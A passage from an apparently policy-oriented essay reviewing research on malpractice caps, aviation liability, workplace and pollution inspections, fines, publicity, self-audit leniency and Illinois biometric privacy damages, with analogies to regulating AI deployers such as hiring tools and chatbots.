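*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) covers a wider range of injuries. It compares preventable hospital injuries in five states that capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with those in 26 states that did not introduce caps in that period. Zabinski and Black measured these injuries with Patient Safety Indicators, which use hospital billing records to identify probable errors, such as accidental cuts during surgery and wounds that reopen.

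In an earlier version of the study, which the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for Jotwell, a broad range of these injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the states with caps. The rise was gradual, so research that stopped soon after a reform could easily have missed it. Deaths did not clearly increase. Zabinski and Black suggest that hospitals and doctors made more mistakes after the caps, but most of the extra mistakes were not serious enough to kill.

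Engstrom found the result intriguing but somewhat surprising, because careless doctors pay for so little of the harm they do. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six of those who sue with a good claim receives nothing. At these rates, a negligently injured patient has about a 1.7% chance of getting paid, and Polinsky and Shavell's formula would require damages of about 60 times the harm. Insurance covers most of what doctors owe.

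Zabinski and Black acknowledge that because only five states adopted caps, any other change in those states' hospitals during the same years could look like an effect of the caps. Caps may also change which patients hospitals admit. A doctor worried about lawsuits may admit patients who are only mildly ill, and stop doing so once a cap reduces the risk. The remaining patients are then sicker on average, so the injury rate can rise even if their care is as good as before.

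### Patients who cannot sue at all

While caps only reduce liability, a rule in the US Military Health System removes it for some care. Active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their families can, and so can any patient the system sends to a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) measured how service members' care differed between military and civilian hospitals, and compared that gap with the gap for other patients to account for general differences between the hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many service members to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

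Spending on inpatient care was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), which summarises research by Frakes and Gruber. Using records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, they also found that patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. They found no evidence that these patients did worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions.

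Liability led doctors to test more in this setting, but the extra tests had no visible benefit. An AI deployer could react similarly by paying for an audit that would impress a jury but was unlikely to reveal anything the deployer would fix. In that case, counting audits would overstate the penalty's success.

The results may not apply to doctors in general. Military doctors are more likely to be salaried, so they have less to gain from ordering extra tests, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people. Military and civilian hospitals also differ in quality. *Public and Private Options in Practice*, by Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, found notably better outcomes when mothers in the military system gave birth off base. The comparison with families should remove such differences, but only if they are the same for service members as for everyone else.

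### Why most malpractice studies find little

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published between 1990 and 2019. Most found no link between greater liability and better care. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

| Outcome | Studies | No evidence that liability improves care | Limited or some evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
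| Obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Even in the last column, most studies found an effect in only some of their analyses. Klick and Stratmann, for example, found no significant sign of deterrence in 25 of 28 tests of how malpractice reforms affected infant deaths. Zabinski and Black were the main exception. In a 2018 version of their work, 62 of 93 tests on non-fatal injuries outside obstetrics showed more harm after caps.

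Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as deterrence. Mello and colleagues treat the fall in complications after joint liability reform as evidence against deterrence, because the reform limited what defendants owed. Currie and MacLeod treat the same fall as evidence for deterrence, because the reform tied each doctor's liability more closely to the doctor's own care. If Currie and MacLeod are right, pooling that reform with damages caps would hide two effects that work in opposite directions.

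The journal's editorial on the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), raises a similar concern about combining subtle changes in state law with measures such as claims and insurance premiums, which could have biased the review towards finding no effect. Doctors tend to know little about the law that applies to them, so a reform may not change how much risk they think they face. Serious injuries are also rare, so researchers may have to pool patients and types of injury to detect an effect, as the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) pointed out in a report on California's cap.

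Mello and colleagues think the weak results also reflect how malpractice liability works. Most negligent injuries never lead to a claim, and many claims have little merit. Insurers seldom raise a doctor's premium after a payout, because one doctor has too few claims to show a pattern. Doctors often don't know what the law requires of them in a given case, and some errors are momentary lapses that no threat of a lawsuit would prevent. Except for Frakes and Gruber's military research, the studies compared places with more and less liability, so they can't show how safe care would be with none.

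The legal standard of care for doctors may matter more than how much they pay in damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found signs that care improved when states changed the standard to require better treatment, but no sign that it got worse after states capped damages. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. This fits Jaeger's finding that people judge reasonable care by what others do. If the law requires only customary local care, a doctor whose local colleagues all provide poor care faces little risk of liability for doing the same.

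In a January 2026 review, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on noneconomic damages generally reduce the use of health services without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members gain from such caps, paid for the review, but anyone can check the list of studies. Courtemanche and Garuccio also point out that most of the older studies ignore a recently recognised source of bias, which can arise when states adopt a law at different times and its effects vary. Many studies examine one reform and leave out others that states passed alongside it.

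Small changes in damages therefore seem to have had little effect on the safety of medical care, though caps may have affected hospital injuries. Companies may respond more strongly than doctors. Mello and colleagues recommend moving liability from doctors to hospitals because hospitals face more suits, often insure themselves or pay premiums based on their own record, and can change how a whole department works. Large AI deployers are more like hospitals, while small ones whose insurers charge every client the same premium are more like doctors.

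### Pilots after the 1994 aviation law

By the early 1990s, American makers of small aircraft blamed lawsuits for the near-collapse of their industry. Sales fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and people could sue over planes built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended makers' liability for most accidents in aircraft more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. The exemption immediately applied to about 65% of small aircraft. Lawsuits fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, according to a government report that Helland and Tabarrok cite.

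*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examines how the owners and pilots of those planes responded to the change in liability. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. It is usually hard to measure with products because a change in liability affects both the maker and the user. Here the makers could do almost nothing, since they had designed and sold the planes at least 18 years earlier. Any change in accidents at the 18-year mark would have to come from the people who flew and maintained the planes.

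In the model in Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper, a crash causes a loss of L and the maker pays a share s of it. Preventing a crash saves the owner only (1 − s)L and the maker only sL, so no split of the loss gives both the full incentive to prevent crashes. Suppose the loss is $1 million and the maker pays 60%. A repair that lowers the chance of a crash by one percentage point prevents $10,000 of expected loss but is worth only $4,000 to the owner. If the maker pays nothing, the owner has a reason to spend up to $10,000 on the repair, but liability gives a maker that is still designing the plane no reason to make it safer.

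Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, they drew half the sample from planes that had crashed at least once, then weighted the results to match the whole fleet. A rough first comparison suggested that accidents among older planes had fallen by 38%. The published analysis found that ending the makers' liability reduced the chance of an accident by about 13.6%, mostly because owners flew somewhat less and changed the kind of flying they did (Mother Jones, *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes*, 2013). They made fewer night flights, for example, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

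The 13.6% fall is in accidents per aircraft, not per hour of flying, so part of it reflects planes that stayed on the ground. The study also can't show how liability affects the design of new aircraft, because makers remained liable for an aircraft's first 18 years. Cessna and Piper both began making small aircraft again soon after the law passed.

Greater liability, as well as lost compensation, may explain why owners became more careful. According to AVweb's *GARA*, the law shifted much of the liability onto owners, pilots, mechanics and the makers of parts. An owner who can no longer claim compensation from Cessna and may face a claim from a passenger has two reasons to check the engine. Aircraft makers stayed liable in some cases, including when they had concealed a defect from the aviation regulator or a plane injured someone on the ground.

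De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts that experts who use AI systems will behave similarly, checking the advice less when the developer will pay for mistakes. But the pilot of an old Cessna is usually on board when it crashes, while a retail chain isn't harmed when its hiring tool rejects the wrong person. Ending the developer's liability would make the chain more careful only if applicants could still sue it and had a reasonable chance of winning.

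### Suppliers who stopped selling to implant makers

Liability can also affect whether companies develop new products. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, compared large American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending as a share of sales. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more research spending, and at the average level they raised it by about 15%. Higher liability costs went with less research spending only where those costs were very high.

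The increase was mainly in research on products, not manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid claims over defective designs. But Viscusi and Moore compared firms that faced different costs and did not observe a sudden change in the law, so other differences between industries could explain part of the pattern. Their turning point is also for manufacturers in the 1980s, and there is no reason to expect the same one for software.

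Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a clearer case of harm in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with Teflon, which broke down in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the few cents' worth of Teflon in each implant. DuPont won nearly all of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. Meanwhile, lawsuits over silicone breast implants were threatening another supplier, Dow Corning. Several large chemical companies then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

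Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. After suppliers of raw materials withdrew from the implant market, implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting of these materials didn't change significantly. The suppliers had many other customers, but the implant makers couldn't easily replace the materials. In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of raw materials from most suits over implants if the materials met the agreed specifications.

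Patent counts measure inventions, not patient safety, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been as bad as Vitek's. But DuPont's response to the lawsuits did nothing to make jaw implants safer. The company had little control over their design, so the sensible choice was to leave the market.

In an earlier article, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that limits on doctors' liability were followed by fewer patents for medical devices. Doctors who fear lawsuits may want safer equipment, which gives its makers a reason to develop it. Holding a product's users liable can therefore encourage its suppliers to innovate, but suppliers who are themselves liable for a product they have little control over may stop supplying it.

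### Whether product liability is worth its cost

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that product liability may do more harm than good for many widely sold products. Polinsky and Shavell found no persuasive statistical evidence that it had made products safer. They doubt its value most where customers would abandon a maker whose product injured people and a regulator already sets safety standards, because liability then adds little to the maker's existing reasons for care. They also consider it an expensive way to compensate victims, since they estimate that legal costs consume about a dollar for every dollar victims receive, and many victims already have insurance for part of their losses.

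John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, that a lack of statistical proof is a poor reason to abandon a body of law, especially when its effects are so hard to measure. Regulators can be slow, underfunded or too close to the industry. Customers often learn about a danger because someone sued over it, so the market pressure that Polinsky and Shavell rely on depends partly on liability. Insurance leaves out many losses, including most pain and suffering. Goldberg and Zipursky also consider it valuable that injured people can hold a company to account, whether or not this prevents future injuries.

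The malpractice studies give Polinsky and Shavell some support, since large differences in liability often had no visible effect on patients. But doctors have more insurance and stronger professional norms than most manufacturers, so the same may not hold for manufacturers. The aviation study is also inconclusive, because the manufacturers it covers could no longer change their planes.

By Polinsky and Shavell's criteria, liability is easier to justify for a hiring tool than for a refund chatbot. Rejected applicants put little market pressure on the retail chain, and Europe's main rules for hiring tools have not taken effect yet. Customers notice a chatbot's mistakes quickly and may switch to a competitor, so liability adds less pressure.

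### Deployers who buy systems they cannot inspect

A retail chain that buys a hiring tool is in some ways like the owner of an old Cessna. It can't change the design, and it may know less about the tool's weaknesses than the vendor does. The Cessna owners still reduced their risk, mainly by flying less and avoiding some kinds of flight. A deployer under pressure would probably limit its use of the tool in the same way before it invested in better tests. It could use the tool to sort applications but not to reject them, or leave it out of hiring for senior jobs. These precautions reduce harm, but a regulator that measured only spending on testing would miss them.

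The birth records suggest that deployers take more care when their share of the damages depends on their own mistakes. Colorado's rule for discrimination suits applies this principle by dividing fault between deployer and developer. The rule works only if a court can tell whose mistake caused the harm. Hospital records often show whether the doctor or the nurse made an error, but a biased score could come from the vendor's training data or from the chain's choice of which past employees to call successful. If a court can't tell which, λ stays low and the chain gains less from its own tests. The chain could improve its position by recording how it configured the tool and requiring the vendor to hand over its test results.

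A legislature that wants to prevent a withdrawal like DuPont's could protect developers from claims over uses they don't control. One model is the 1998 act, which protects suppliers only if they deliver what they promised. An equivalent rule for AI could protect developers only if they publish accurate test results and list the uses they haven't tested. This would give deployers some of the information they can't produce themselves.

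The aviation law is a poor model for exempting AI developers more broadly. Congress ended liability for planes that manufacturers had finished decades earlier, so the change could do little to reduce the care taken in building them. Most AI developers update their models every few months and could fix many of the defects that deployers find. An exemption would weaken their incentive to do so.

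## What inspections and fines did in workplaces and polluting plants

Safety and environmental regulators can inspect a site and fine the company for a missing guardrail or an illegal discharge before anyone gets hurt, whereas damages for medical errors and plane crashes are owed only after an injury. These fines are conduct-based, like a fine for using an unaudited hiring tool, and regulators have decades of records on them. Much of the research concerns the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in 29 states, and the state agencies that do the same job in the other 21.

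### Inspections chosen by lottery

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been injured there. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of inspections. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem by studying workplaces in dangerous industries that California chose at random for inspection from 1996 to 2006. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions.

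In a study of randomized workplace safety inspections, injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, according to Levine's testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). The improvement lasted at least five years, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales at the inspected firms. They counted workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make an inspected firm look more dangerous. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. A regulator that counts the errors chatbot companies report might see a similar jump after a penalty, even if the chatbots had improved.

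California picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves because they didn't have the list California had drawn from. For that reason, the Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as moderate in its review.

A larger federal lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010, produced a weaker result. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That figure understates the effect, because within three years OSHA also inspected about a quarter of the workplaces it had not picked in a given year's lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson,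 Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the reduction at 9% over five years, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented. The paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

Inspections in other countries also seem to reduce injuries. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled European and North American studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

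Levine estimates that each California inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Most of that estimate is based on an insurer's survey in which executives guessed at the indirect costs of injuries, so the true savings could be much lower. Even so, some firms had apparently left hazards in place that would have been cheaper to fix. An inspection can correct that mistake, but higher damages may not if managers underestimate the risk.

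### Inspections that end without a fine

Fines seem to reduce injuries beyond what inspectors' advice achieves. Wayne Gray, an economist who has studied OSHA since the 1980s, told Safety+Health, in *OSHA enforcement*, that injuries fell significantly after inspections that led to a penalty, but not to the same degree after other inspections. Scholz and Gray's *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* found that 10% more inspections with penalties predicted 2% fewer accidents in manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985.

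The difference in injuries after inspections with and without fines doesn't prove that the fines themselves matter, because repairs alone could account for it. An inspector who imposes a fine has found something wrong and usually orders the company to fix it, while one who imposes no fine may have found nothing to fix.

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examined water pollution from pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect on the statewide rate. Nobody had ordered the other mills to repair anything, so they were probably reacting to evidence that the regulator was willing to punish.

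About 98% of these mills met their limits in an average month, so cutting violations by two-thirds would lower the share in violation from about 2% to under 1%. The mills also knew what their permits allowed and could measure what they discharged, whereas a retail chain that reads about a fine for a biased hiring tool may not know whether its own tool has the same fault.

### Larger fines and more inspections in mines

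American mines seem to have responded more to inspections than to fines, unlike Friesen's students, who responded more to large fines than to frequent inspections. In April 2007 the federal mine safety agency raised its fines, and the average fine more than tripled. In October it announced that it would carry out every inspection the law required, four a year for underground mines and two for surface mines. *Regulation Enforcement* (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022) found no fall in accidents after the fines rose, but did find a fall in areas where the local office actually increased inspections.

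| Accidents per mine per quarter | 2004 to March 2007 | April to December 2007 (higher fines) | 2008–2009 (higher fines, more inspections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, larger increase in inspections | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.318 |
| Surface, other mines | 0.252 | 0.235 | 0.220 |
| Underground, larger increase in inspections | 2.611 | 2.729 | 2.492 |
| Underground, other mines | 1.745 | 1.652 | 1.455 |

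Gmeiner and Gmeiner estimate that extra inspections reduced accidents by roughly 40% in surface mines and 20% in underground mines by the end of 2009. The averages in the table show much smaller differences, and underground mines without the extra inspections improved more than those with them. The estimates are larger because they compare each group with its own earlier trend. Accidents were already falling before 2007 in the other mines, but began to fall only afterwards in the mines that got more inspections. The method is reasonable, but its result depends heavily on how the earlier trends would have continued.

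The higher fines had also been in force for only about six months when the inspection plan began. The extra inspections came when fines were already high, so they might have had less effect under the old, lower fines. Gmeiner and Gmeiner warn against drawing general conclusions about fines and inspections from their results.

The typical fine was still small. In the government's own example, one coal company's average fine rose from $68 to $586, which may be less than the cost of fixing a hazard. The same reform also allowed fines of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations, and these much larger penalties had a visible effect on the mines that incurred them. Li (2022), in *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity*, found that injuries in coal mines fell by 20% after a flagrant violation. Productivity also fell by 6%, so safety was expensive for these mines.

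### The 2016 increase in OSHA's maximum fines

In August 2016 OSHA raised its maximum fines by 78%, the first increase since 1990. Congress had ordered agencies to make a one-time adjustment for inflation, and the Department of Labor (2016) did so for all its safety agencies. The maximum rose from $7,000 to $12,471 for a serious violation and from $70,000 to $124,709 for a wilful or repeated one, according to Mondaq's *OSHA and MSHA Increase Penalties for Workplace Safety Violations*.

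No published study appears to have isolated the effect of this increase on safety. Haynes Boone's *Penalties for State OSHA Programs May Increase* (2017) reports that some states with their own agencies disputed that they had to match the increase. This could make a good natural experiment, in which researchers compare injuries in those states with injuries in states where OSHA itself sets the fines.

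There is a simple reason to expect little from the increase. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, models a plant that can fix a hazard now or wait for an inspector, who will impose a fine and also order the repair. Let C be the cost of the repair, δ what the plant saves through fewer injuries, π the chance of an inspection and F the fine. The plant fixes the hazard in advance if δ − C ≥ −F × π/(1 − π), which rearranges to:

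F ≥ (C − δ) × (1 − π)/π

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. If a plant has a 1% chance of inspection, the fine must be $99,000 to justify a repair that costs the plant $1,000 more than it saves. The old maximum fine for a serious violation justified a repair with a net cost of up to about $71, and the new maximum about $126. Inspectors visit dangerous workplaces more often, but most fines are well below the maximum. Watson puts the average at about $5,000. If inspectors visited a quarter of workplaces each year, a $3,000 fine would be enough to justify the same repair.

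The formula also changes the fine needed in the earlier example of the retail chain that could skip a $139,000 test with a 20% chance of getting caught. If the regulator only imposes a fine, the fine must exceed $695,000. If the regulator also makes the chain run the test, a fine above $556,000 is enough, because a chain that gets caught no longer saves the cost of the test.

Watson also compared plants that OSHA had fined with similar plants that it had inspected but not fined. Plants with fines below $100 per worker grew by about 5% and were half as likely to close. Plants with higher fines were 70% more likely to close, although the risk was still under 2%. A fine of a few thousand dollars seldom bankrupts a factory, and Watson thinks repair costs and damage to the plant's reputation explain most of the closures. The average fine per worker was $12 for a lead violation, which a plant can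 often fix by washing work clothes, and $6,500 for a violation involving methylene chloride, a solvent that requires expensive air filters.

AI deployers might divide in the same way. Air Canada could have saved money by checking its chatbot against its own fare page, so a small fine or an inspection might have been enough to make it do so. A hospital that has to replace a diagnostic system may stop using AI for that task, as some of Watson's plants stopped operating.

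### Press releases as a penalty

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications about any workplace fined above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. It didn't announce the cutoff. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA would issue a press release only about the first. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared what happened near workplaces just above and just below the cutoff.

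After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's fine, it found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. An ordinary inspection has a smaller effect, reducing later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%, according to Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020). Injuries also fell after press releases. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. A 2017 draft of the paper gave a conservative minimum of 40, so the number depends heavily on the assumptions.

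Only firms in areas with strong unions improved after the press releases. Johnson thinks employers worried that workers could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. If the press releases had worked mainly by reminding managers that OSHA exists, firms in other areas should have improved too.

Publicity could help an AI regulator with few inspectors influence many companies, but only if it reaches people who can hurt those companies. Customers can abandon an airline with an unreliable chatbot, and a hospital can cancel its contract with a software vendor. Applicants rejected by a retail chain's hiring tool don't work for the chain and have no union there, so news that the tool is biased might frighten other chains only if it also worried their customers or lawyers.

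### Fines that rise for repeat violators

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats air polluters more harshly if they leave violations unresolved. It can designate a plant a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. Escalating fines can prompt the same repair as a uniform fine while charging the plant less, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a plant that will close in two years has a faulty valve, which causes one violation a year until the plant replaces it for $30,000. The plant learns about the fault from its first violation, so a new valve can prevent only the second. A uniform fine must exceed $30,000 per violation to make the replacement worthwhile, and the plant has to pay that fine for its first violation. If the regulator instead charges $1,000 for the first violation and $31,000 for the second, the plant still replaces the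 valve but pays only $1,000 in fines.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effect of escalation by fitting a model of when plants invest in pollution control to enforcement data. In their simulations, if the EPA stopped escalating but collected the same amount in fines, damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep the damage constant without escalation, the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines. The EPA has never tried such a policy, so these estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how plants plan ahead.

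Colorado escalates penalties in a simple way, by denying repeat violators its 60-day cure period, and New York City raises its maximum fine after the first violation. But a plant replaces its valve because it expects the regulator to come back, and Colorado's enforcement budget is so small that a retail chain that receives only a warning may reasonably doubt that anyone will check again.

### Leniency for companies that report themselves

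A company that audits itself may find violations more cheaply than an inspector could, but the audit report can become evidence against it. The EPA tried to solve this with its Audit Policy, which took effect in 1996. NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for companies considering a self-audit, describes the policy as a formal statement of how the agency will use its powers, not a law.

An EPA fine usually has two parts. One takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes it according to how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the second part if the company found the violation through systematic checks, reported it promptly and corrected it. If the company found it another way, the EPA cuts the second part by 75%. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

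A few thousand companies have reported their own violations, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, but the typical violation was fairly minor, often a failure to file paperwork. The structure of the fine helps explain why. Suppose a plant saved $40,000 by not installing a filter and would owe that amount plus $200,000 in penalties if caught. If it reports itself, it pays only the $40,000. If it keeps quiet and has a 10% chance of getting caught, it expects to pay $24,000, so it keeps quiet. A plant that forgot to file a form saved almost nothing, so it loses little by confessing.

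Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves seem to have complied better afterwards and improved their environmental performance, according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011). Regulators also inspected them less. An earlier version of the paper found these improvements at facilities with good records but no sign of them at those with a history of problems. Companies chose whether to take part, so some may have been improving already.

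Many states passed audit-privilege laws, which let a company keep its environmental audit out of court. Some states also granted immunity from penalties for violations the company disclosed and fixed. The EPA opposed these laws because companies could use them to hide evidence of pollution. It is hard to tell whether the laws led to more audits, since a company that uses the privilege has no reason to publish what it found.

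### Legal protection for AI test results

A legal privilege that kept AI test records out of court would address Ramakrishnan's concern that they help the other side. In the earlier example of the partly repairable chatbot, the retail chain did not test because its records would have let all victims prove their claims, instead of 60%. With the privilege, testing would cost the chain $210,000 on average instead of $250,000. That is less than the $240,000 it expects to pay without a test, so it would test and make the repair. Expected harm would fall from $400,000 to $100,000, and the part that customers never recover would fall from $160,000 to $40,000, so customers would be better off despite losing the evidence. If the chain would have tested anyway, the privilege would only make it harder for customers to get compensation.

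The EPA's approach gives the public more in return than the Texas exemption does, because a company has to report and correct a violation before it gets any leniency. The Texas exemption covers violations that a company discovers through its own tests, but doesn't require the company to report them. Leniency from a regulator also can't protect a company from private lawsuits, so a deployer that fears a class action more than a fine may still prefer not to look for violations.

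Checking what companies report is a bigger difficulty. An inspector can sample the water at a paper mill's outlet and compare it with the limit in the mill's permit. Suppose a regulator limited a refund chatbot to one wrong answer in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the chatbot met the limit, the inspector would need to see about 3,000 correct answers in a row and know the right answer to every question. The questions would also have to resemble those that customers ask, and the result might no longer hold if the company updated the model the following week.

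Hiring tools are even harder to check. An inspector can calculate how often a tool selects men and women, but can't tell whether it rejected good applicants without knowing how they would have performed in the job. Regulators may therefore end up fining deployers for missing audits and notices, which are easy to check. That could work if the required audit is a good one, but if it is poor, companies may comply fully while their systems remain as unreliable as before.

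## Statutory damages and class actions in privacy law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) lets people sue companies that break its notice and consent rules, and they have filed well over a thousand lawsuits. The law covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a company must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get the person's written consent. The damages section, Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20*, lets a person claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if those are higher, plus lawyers' fees.

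The law is a useful precedent for AI because most companies sued under it are deployers, typically employers that bought a fingerprint time clock from a vendor and never asked their workers to sign a form.

### From two lawsuits a year to hundreds

Lawyers filed only about two suits a year under the law from 2008 to 2016, according to *DMCAR Trend #4* by Maatman and Riley, who defend companies against class actions. Many employers seem to have ignored the law. The hamburger chain White Castle, for example, began scanning employees' fingerprints in 2004 but did not get the consent of Latrina Cothron, who managed one of its restaurants, until 2018, according to Quimbee's *Cothron v. White Castle Systems, Inc*.

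Suppose the retail chain has 1,000 employees in Illinois and would spend $10 on each, or $10,000 in total, to explain the time clock and collect a signature. If each employee could win $1,000, the chain would owe $1 million, so the forms would save money on average if the chance of a successful suit exceeded 1%. With two suits a year in the whole state, the chance was far lower.

Lawsuits under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act rose after *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). Six Flags had taken a fingerprint from Stacy Rosenbach's 14-year-old son for his theme park season pass, and argued that she couldn't sue because he had suffered no harm. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of his rights under the act was enough. It reasoned that liability without proof of injury gives companies the "strongest possible incentive" to prevent problems (quoted in Legal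 Newsline's *IL Supreme Court*), and that compliance should cost little.

*Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger, 2023), written for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, counted 9 filings in 2018, 134 in 2019 and 209 in 2020. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) counted only federal cases and found a rise from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020. The sums in the statute had not changed since 2008, but companies had become more likely to have to pay them. This could have been a good natural experiment on how the chance of a penalty affects compliance, but these studies counted lawsuits and did not measure how many employers collected consent before and after the ruling.

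### Counting scans or counting people

In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a company violates the act every time it scans someone without consent, not just the first time. White Castle warned that it could owe $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million for each of the roughly 9,500 past and current employees the claim covered, a count taken from a Washington Legal Foundation (2023) article by lawyers for the US Chamber of Commerce.

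In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same method. The table applies both rules to an employer whose 1,000 workers each scan a finger four times a day for 200 days.

| Rule | Violations that count | Total at $1,000 | Total at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan (2023) | 800,000 | $800 million | $4 billion |
| One award per person (2024) | 1,000 | $1 million | $5 million |

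The totals in the second row could double if the employer also sent the scans to a vendor, because the statute limits awards for collection and for disclosure in separate paragraphs.

The two rules also create different incentives for an employer that discovers its mistake late. Under the 2023 rule, each extra working day adds 4,000 scans and $4 million in potential damages, so the employer has a strong reason to switch off the clock immediately. Another day adds no damages under the 2024 rule unless someone new starts work. For AI, an award per person would likewise give a deployer a reason to test before launch but little reason to withdraw a faulty system quickly, unless it keeps reaching new people.

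The $17 billion was never a realistic forecast. As Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA rulings highlight safety valve for defendants* (2023) points out, the majority in *Cothron* noted that the statute allows damages but doesn't require them, and quoted an earlier opinion that a judge could set an award to deter violations "without destroying a defendant's business". The three dissenters were not reassured, since neither the court nor the legislature had told judges how to choose the amount. In July 2023, the four judges in the majority refused to rehear the case, according to Claims Journal (2023).

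Whether the 2024 limit covered older cases was disputed until April 2026, when the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that it did. The judges reasoned that the legislature had changed only the remedy, not companies' duties. One worker in that appeal had scanned his finger about 1,500 times, which would have been worth $7.5 million without the limit (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). The Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree, and its view would prevail because this is a question of state law.

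### What companies actually paid

Only one BIPA class action had reached a jury verdict by early 2024. The railway BNSF used a vendor's fingerprint system to let truck drivers through its gates, and in 2022 a jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations. The judge awarded $5,000 for each, or $228 million in total. He had counted one violation per driver, according to Harger, so the 2024 limit would not have reduced the award. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Limiting Damages Applies Retroactively* recounts that after *Cothron* he ordered a new trial on damages, because the amount was for a jury to decide, and that BNSF settled for $75 million. The settlement came to about $1,645 per driver. BNSF faced the claim even though the vendor had installed and managed the system.

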